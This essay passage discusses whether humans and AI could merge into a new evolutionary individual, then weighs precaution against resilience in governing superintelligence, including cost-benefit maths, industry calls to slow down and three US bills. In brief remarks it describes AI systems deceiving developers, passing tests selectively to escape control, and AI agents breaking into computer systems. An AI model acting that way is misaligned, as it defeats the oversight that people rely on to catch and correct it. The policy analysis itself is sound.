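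### One system for everyone

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg described a different path in a 2025 opinion piece, which Bownds (2025) excerpts in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*. They imagine an AI that is spread throughout the world's institutions and works as a unified system but does not reproduce. It would learn from people, advise them and change its own code in response. People would supply the energy and reproduce, while the AI handled information.

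*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology press release on the piece, lists early signs of such a transition. AI already influences which potential partners people meet and what education and jobs they get. People train AI, which then changes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions.

In this scenario, children inherit their parents' genes but not the AI, which is already part of the environment they grow up in. The evidence to look for would be that people who fitted in with the system left more descendants than those who did not. Dating apps might produce such a difference, but so did arranged marriage and the bicycle, which let villagers court people further from home.

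Dependence alone is weak evidence of merger. Large cities would quickly be in trouble without electricity, but nobody thinks people and power grids have become one organism. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* gives a more demanding sign of merger: the parts can no longer survive alone.

A single worldwide system also has no rivals, so selection cannot favour it over alternatives. Bownds reports that Rainey and Hochberg suggest competing cultures might each combine with their own AI. That would supply some variation, but the outcome of a contest among three or four giant blocs would depend heavily on luck. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* concedes the main limitation, which is that a human–AI combination that does not reproduce stays largely outside the definition of an evolutionary individual.

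### When a product becomes a part

Most accounts of evolutionary transitions begin with separate lineages that join. The 2026 paper considers what Rainey calls an *autogenic* transition, in which something new that a lineage produces later becomes an inherited part of a new individual.

Most things that lineages produce never lead to a major evolutionary transition. When a cell duplicates a gene, the extra copy may evolve a new function, but it remains one gene among many in the same organism. Tools and language have changed human evolution but still depend on the people who use them. Laboratory experiments with microbes come closer. In some, mutant cells that exploited a simple group ended up spreading it, a role like that of eggs and sperm in an animal.

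The paper describes three routes by which people and AI might combine and adds a possible variant involving businesses.

| Route | What passes to the next generation | Who receives it | What researchers could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting AI system that never reproduces | Human genes and habits, while the AI simply persists | Children who grow up with the system | People who rely on it leaving more descendants |
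| AI lineages that copy themselves and pair with people | The traits of each partner and the tie between them | Human children and new AI copies | Human and AI family trees that branch together |
| AI as part of a child's upbringing | The contents of the parents' AI | The child | Children's AI resembling their parents', with effects on the number of grandchildren |
| Businesses organised by portable AI | Routines, training methods and ways of deciding | A new firm | New firms that resemble their parent firms, some of which found more firms than others |

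Only the third route, in which parents pass AI to their children, would be a clear case of an autogenic transition. If AI had already become an independent lineage, its partnership with people would be an ordinary merger, like the one that produced complex cells.

Businesses could change much faster than families. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. If a firm's methods were stored in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to another city and hire new people to work with it. Market competition might favour the firms that copied themselves best, and those firms would keep the employees who followed the AI's routines. Restaurant chains do something similar with operations manuals, but an AI system could also adjust its instructions and assess job applicants.

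This would still not merge people with AI in the narrow sense, because employees would have their children outside the firm and each new branch would recruit strangers. The AI and its routines would reproduce as a unit, with people as a resource it needed. Someone worried about who controls the future might find this more troubling than a merger.

Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) sets out how biologists could recognise one of these outcomes, partly because a familiar tool is easy to overlook. It does not predict any of them.

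### People as mitochondria

The Santa Fe Institute, where Hochberg is an external professor, reports that he and Rainey think people could become components of a larger whole coordinated by AI (*Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?*, 2025). But Hochberg calls such a change "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many transitions produced more complex and stable forms of life even though the parts lost their autonomy.

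A stable whole can be bad for its parts. In the complex cell, one of the original microbes gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes and now mainly supplies energy. The 2026 paper warns that people could end up like the mitochondria. Having created AI would not protect them, because selection on the combined system would favour whichever arrangement reproduced best.

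In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues give another reason why the parts tend to become simpler. Intelligent parts may be more useful to a group, but simple ones are easier to control. Selection on human–AI combinations might therefore favour people who follow the AI's advice over people who question it.

Carlsmith found it reassuring that people, unlike chimpanzees, can steer what comes after them. But people can do this only while they still decide how AI is copied and who must use it. Once selection acted on the combination of people and AI, people would lose the advantage of having made the AI.

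Such a merger might be neither a superintelligence nor a major event. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, points out that something can have properties of an evolutionary individual without being organised as a single mind. An oak tree, for example, is an evolutionary individual but does not make plans. Open Forum writes that a human–machine individual would definitely count as a major transition, but *The first major transition* notes that changes in individuality accompany every symbiosis, and symbioses are common. The origin of the complex cell counts as a major transition partly because every animal and plant descends from that cell. Nobody could tell in advance whether a human–AI merger would have comparable descendants.

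### Life, language and AI

Qi judges AI by a much looser standard that doesn't require a new individual. He describes three major changes in what carries and processes the most complex information on Earth. First, life stored information in DNA and RNA, so useful traits could outlast the organism that had them. Second, language let people pass on experience without waiting for genes to change. He counts AI as the third because machines can now do some of the complex processing that only human brains could do before.

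If a major transition requires only a new way of passing information between generations, writing clearly qualifies. A clay tablet can preserve a law for centuries after everyone who remembered it has died. Printing has a weaker case because it copies what writing already stores, though far more cheaply and consistently than scribes could. *Broadening Ontologization Design* (2025) applies Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's idea this broadly and treats the spread of digital technology as the latest in a long series of information transitions. By that standard, AI would count as another transition, but so would ordinary storage tools such as the filing cabinet.

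Speed doesn't distinguish a major evolutionary transition from a general-purpose technology. Qi expects people and AI together to accelerate civilisation as language once did, but technologies such as printing and the telegraph also helped knowledge spread faster.

Qi applies a stricter test, which is whether a technology can interpret information and make judgements itself. He counts writing as part of the language stage and argues that earlier information technologies improved storage, transmission and retrieval but left interpretation and judgement to people. A printed manual on bridge-building is no use until somebody reads it, whereas an AI agent can read the manual, notice that it doesn't cover the soil at a particular site and work out a change to the foundations. Unlike writing and printing, AI passes this test for a growing range of tasks.

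Language doesn't clearly qualify as a new way of processing information. Brains were interpreting the world and making judgements long before anyone spoke, and language mainly added a better way to share the results. If the list is based on processing, the first nervous systems have a stronger claim to a place on it than language does. Language does belong on a list based on transmission, but so does writing. Qi's three stages require both tests, because language qualifies mainly by transmission and AI mainly by processing.

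The contrast between AI and the printed book holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on the list. AI is the first way of recording knowledge that can also apply it without a human reader.

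## Should governments treat superintelligence as a special case?

Governments usually learn how to regulate a technology from the harm it does. The main argument for treating superintelligence differently is that people might not recover from the first serious mistake. Opponents think drastic controls would create other dangers, and would rather invest in *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it.

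### What counts as special

Governments already license drugs and inspect aircraft, so strict rules alone wouldn't make AI a special case. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan list three features that make an intervention "extraordinary". It responds to harm that people expect but haven't yet seen. It restricts those who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose model a criminal misuses. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

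The second feature fits misuse better than loss of control. A company whose own AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers is much closer to being responsible than a company whose customer uses its AI to break in.

By this standard, the US government has already intervened in extraordinary ways. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers because officials found it had similar capabilities. Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), so lawmakers are partly deciding how to govern powers that officials already use.

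### Acting before there is proof

In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues invoke the *precautionary principle*, in the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. They add that some experts think AI could lead to the collapse of human society, and conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

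That conclusion goes further than the Rio wording, which covers only cost-effective measures. Planning for the worst outcome also isn't enough to decide what to do, because restrictions have worst outcomes too. For example, if restrictions left one government in control of the only superintelligence, that government could use it to rule permanently.

In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements could show which. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet.

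This is a good reason to fund research. But unlike watching an asteroid, studying advanced AI can bring it closer, because developers learn how it behaves partly by building it.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

A simple rule makes the disagreement easier to see. Let C be the cost of a precaution, L the size of the loss it might prevent, and p the probability that it prevents that loss. The precaution is worth taking when:

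p × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying the most advanced models by several months costs $100 billion and is meant to prevent a loss of $50 trillion, a little less than half of the world's annual output.

| | Worried government | Sceptical government |
|---|---|---|
| p | 1% | 0.1% |
| p × L | $500 billion | $50 billion |
| C | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Verdict | Delay the models | Don't delay them |

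The two governments agree about everything except p, and the verdict changes at $100 billion ÷ $50 trillion, or 0.2%.

The variable p is only the part of the risk that a given precaution removes, but it is easily confused with the total risk, which Carlsmith estimated at 5%. If a delay lowered the total from 5% to 4.9%, p would be 0.1%, and even someone who accepted Carlsmith's estimate should reject the delay at this price.

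The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for a warning and paying for the precaution only if one comes. If the danger is real, let w be the chance that a clear warning arrives in time to act. The expected cost of waiting is then:

p × [w × C + (1 − w) × L]

With the worried government's numbers, waiting costs about $51 billion if w is 90%, which is less than spending $100 billion now. If w is 50%, waiting costs about $251 billion, so acting now is better. Waiting is better only if w is above about 80%.

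Much of the argument over irreversible errors is about w. The incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, suggest that warnings can come well before a catastrophe. But faster AI research leaves less time to respond, and a deceptive system might give no warning. A warning also helps only if a government can act on it quickly.

### Numbers that nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash because they have records of millions of drivers, and poker players can work out their odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable records or an exact model for AI catastrophe, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by a factor of ten or more. In the example above, a factor of ten can reverse the decision.

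The size of the loss, L, is no easier to agree on. Some people count extinction as the loss of everyone who might ever have lived, which can make L practically infinite. Any precaution with any chance of helping would then be justified, whatever its drawbacks. This leads to contradictory demands, since a government would have to ban AI in case it killed everyone and also hurry to build it in case only AI could stop the next pandemic.

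Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who fears AI could make a similar objection to developers, who expose everyone to a risk that most people never agreed to take.

A government that declines to spend $100 billion to prevent a $50 trillion loss is acting as if p were below 0.2%, even if it has never estimated p. The rule is therefore more useful for finding the probability at which a decision changes than for making the decision. That probability is tiny for cheap measures. An incident-reporting system that cost $100 million would pay for itself if it had a one in 500,000 chance of preventing the same loss, so people who disagree widely about AI could all accept it.

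### Precautions that add risk

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose *nonproliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on publishing model weights. If only a few companies may build advanced models, most software will depend on them, and one flaw will affect everything built on those models. Similarly, computer worms spread rapidly in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on restriction would also be badly prepared if someone leaked the weights. Only researchers at the permitted companies would have the deep access that safety research needs.

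The decision rule can include such side effects. If a precaution adds a probability q of some other loss M, it is worth taking only when:

p × L > C + (q × M)

Suppose the worried government's delay also drives smaller developers out of business, and this adds a 2% chance (q) of a $25 trillion loss. The expected cost of the delay becomes $100 billion + $500 billion = $600 billion, which is more than the $500 billion benefit, so the delay is no longer worth it. But q is as hard to estimate as p.

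Resilience measures target the later steps of an attack. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, which makes bioterrorism harder whether or not the terrorist used AI. Hospitals, schools and power companies can use AI to find their security flaws before attackers do. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because it would be too dangerous for a society facing an abnormal technology to slow down its defences.

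But resilience is a poor answer to permanent loss of control, because recovery requires people who can still make decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that organisations would test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, and that these tests would reveal bad behaviour. A system that could tell minor tasks from major ones might still pass. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it.

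They concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these proposals cautiously and be ready to change course. But changing course may not be possible with open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Power lines and reactors

Electricity and nuclear power are examples of the two approaches. The first power stations opened without federal licences, and most safety rules followed accidents. In October 1889 a lineman, John Feeks, died in the wires above a crowded Manhattan street, and within months the city was cutting down dangerous overhead lines. Insurers, who had to pay for electrical fires, helped fund a testing laboratory in 1894, and the first national wiring code followed in 1897. These accidents killed people, but each was small enough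 for society to learn from.

Congress put nuclear technology under government control in 1946, a year after Hiroshima. It let private companies own reactors from 1954 but required a federal licence for each one. Since the late 1970s, federal inspectors have worked full-time at American nuclear plants.

| | Electricity | Nuclear power | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When rules came | Mostly after accidents | Before the first commercial reactors | Some before harm, some after |
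| Worst plausible accident | A large fire or a long blackout | A region unsafe to live in for decades | Disputed, up to permanent loss of human control |
| What it takes to make another | Generators and cables | A reactor and nuclear fuel | A copy of the weights and enough chips |

Strict nuclear regulation shows that precaution can make a technology safer and still lead to deaths. Nobody has shown that radiation from an accident at a commercial American plant killed a member of the public. But expensive reactors left more of the market to coal, whose smoke kills people. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. If AI would find new medicines, delaying it could also lead to deaths.

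Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Even these efforts could work only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best.

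The history of nuclear weapons is also more encouraging than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. AI has a partial bottleneck too, because few factories can make advanced chips. Controlling chips could slow the training of new frontier models but would do little about a model that people had already copied, and cheaper training would weaken these controls further.

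Kapoor and Narayanan's other precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The episode is a fair warning about overreaction, though officials feared that criminals would communicate in secret, not that the software would act by itself.

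### Calls to slow down, from the companies themselves

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for coordination, not to slow down immediately.

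The signatories appealed to the government because each company faces what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but any that slowed alone would lose customers and staff while the others carried on. Countries face the same problem, so the signatories wanted an international effort.

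Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed that the government require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). In November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

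David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. He had earlier said that AI safety was up to developers and that public fear was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He would rely on product liability instead of requiring approval in advance (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

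Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they could afford to pay for. It works less well for a $50 trillion loss, which is far more than any company could pay, and it doesn't work at all if the courts don't survive the disaster. Congress faced a milder form of this problem in 1957, when it capped the nuclear industry's liability because private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents.

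The charge of regulatory capture should be taken seriously, because compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. A $20 million safety programme costs 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 40% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. In October, Sacks warned that a bill Anthropic had drafted would eventually reach far smaller companies, because it covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

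Hashim (2026), who supports strict regulation, argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the same draft is too weak and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Both critics could be right, since a law can burden start-ups and still require little of the largest companies. Lawmakers can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting smaller firms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ calculations, and added further tiers based on how much a company spends on AI (Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)).

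### Three proposals in Congress

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
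|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Lori Trahan | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Rules for new models | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet standards the government sets |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

MONITOR comes closest to reactor licensing, and SAFE's evaluators resemble the inspectors who work at nuclear plants. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so it combines liability, the tool Sacks prefers, with the kind of advance control he opposes.

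Only SAFE deals directly with AI that speeds up AI research. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. SAFE is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

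Lawmakers can pass such laws without first settling whether superintelligence is coming. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)), which is as much harm as an industrial accident can do.

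Other members of Congress want more drastic measures. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch" and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, but senators expected neither proposal to move forward (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Measures both camps accept

Kapoor and Narayanan say they agree with people who consider AI abnormal on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. In their original essay, they also support incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want incident reporting and outside checks (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), as does much of the safety movement. In a September letter to the Senate,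 a coalition that includes the advocacy group ARI called for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

These measures are cheap and raise w, the chance of a timely warning. In the earlier example, raising w from 50% to 90% cut the expected cost of waiting from $251 billion to $51 billion, so a reporting system that achieved this would be worth about $200 billion to a government that had chosen to wait. It would be worth much less if the government couldn't act on the reports, so the tools that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories want would make warnings more valuable.

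How much warning a reporting system gives depends on which incidents companies must report. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, state laws require some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause actual harm. A federal draft from June would drop that requirement, so companies would have to report more near misses. But the draft leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, which may be the most useful warnings.

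The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a rule requiring outside tests before release would constrain developers only as far as the government's AI testing centre had the staff to keep up. It suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because they would have only about five frontier companies to cover. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has meanwhile told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

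Both sides see value in testing models before release, but they disagree about what should happen when a model fails. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing could give defenders time to prepare, but they fear that a power to forbid releases would keep expanding as models improved. Supporters of the three proposals think a test is of little use if the company can release the model anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic both propose outside evaluation, but they also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a release.
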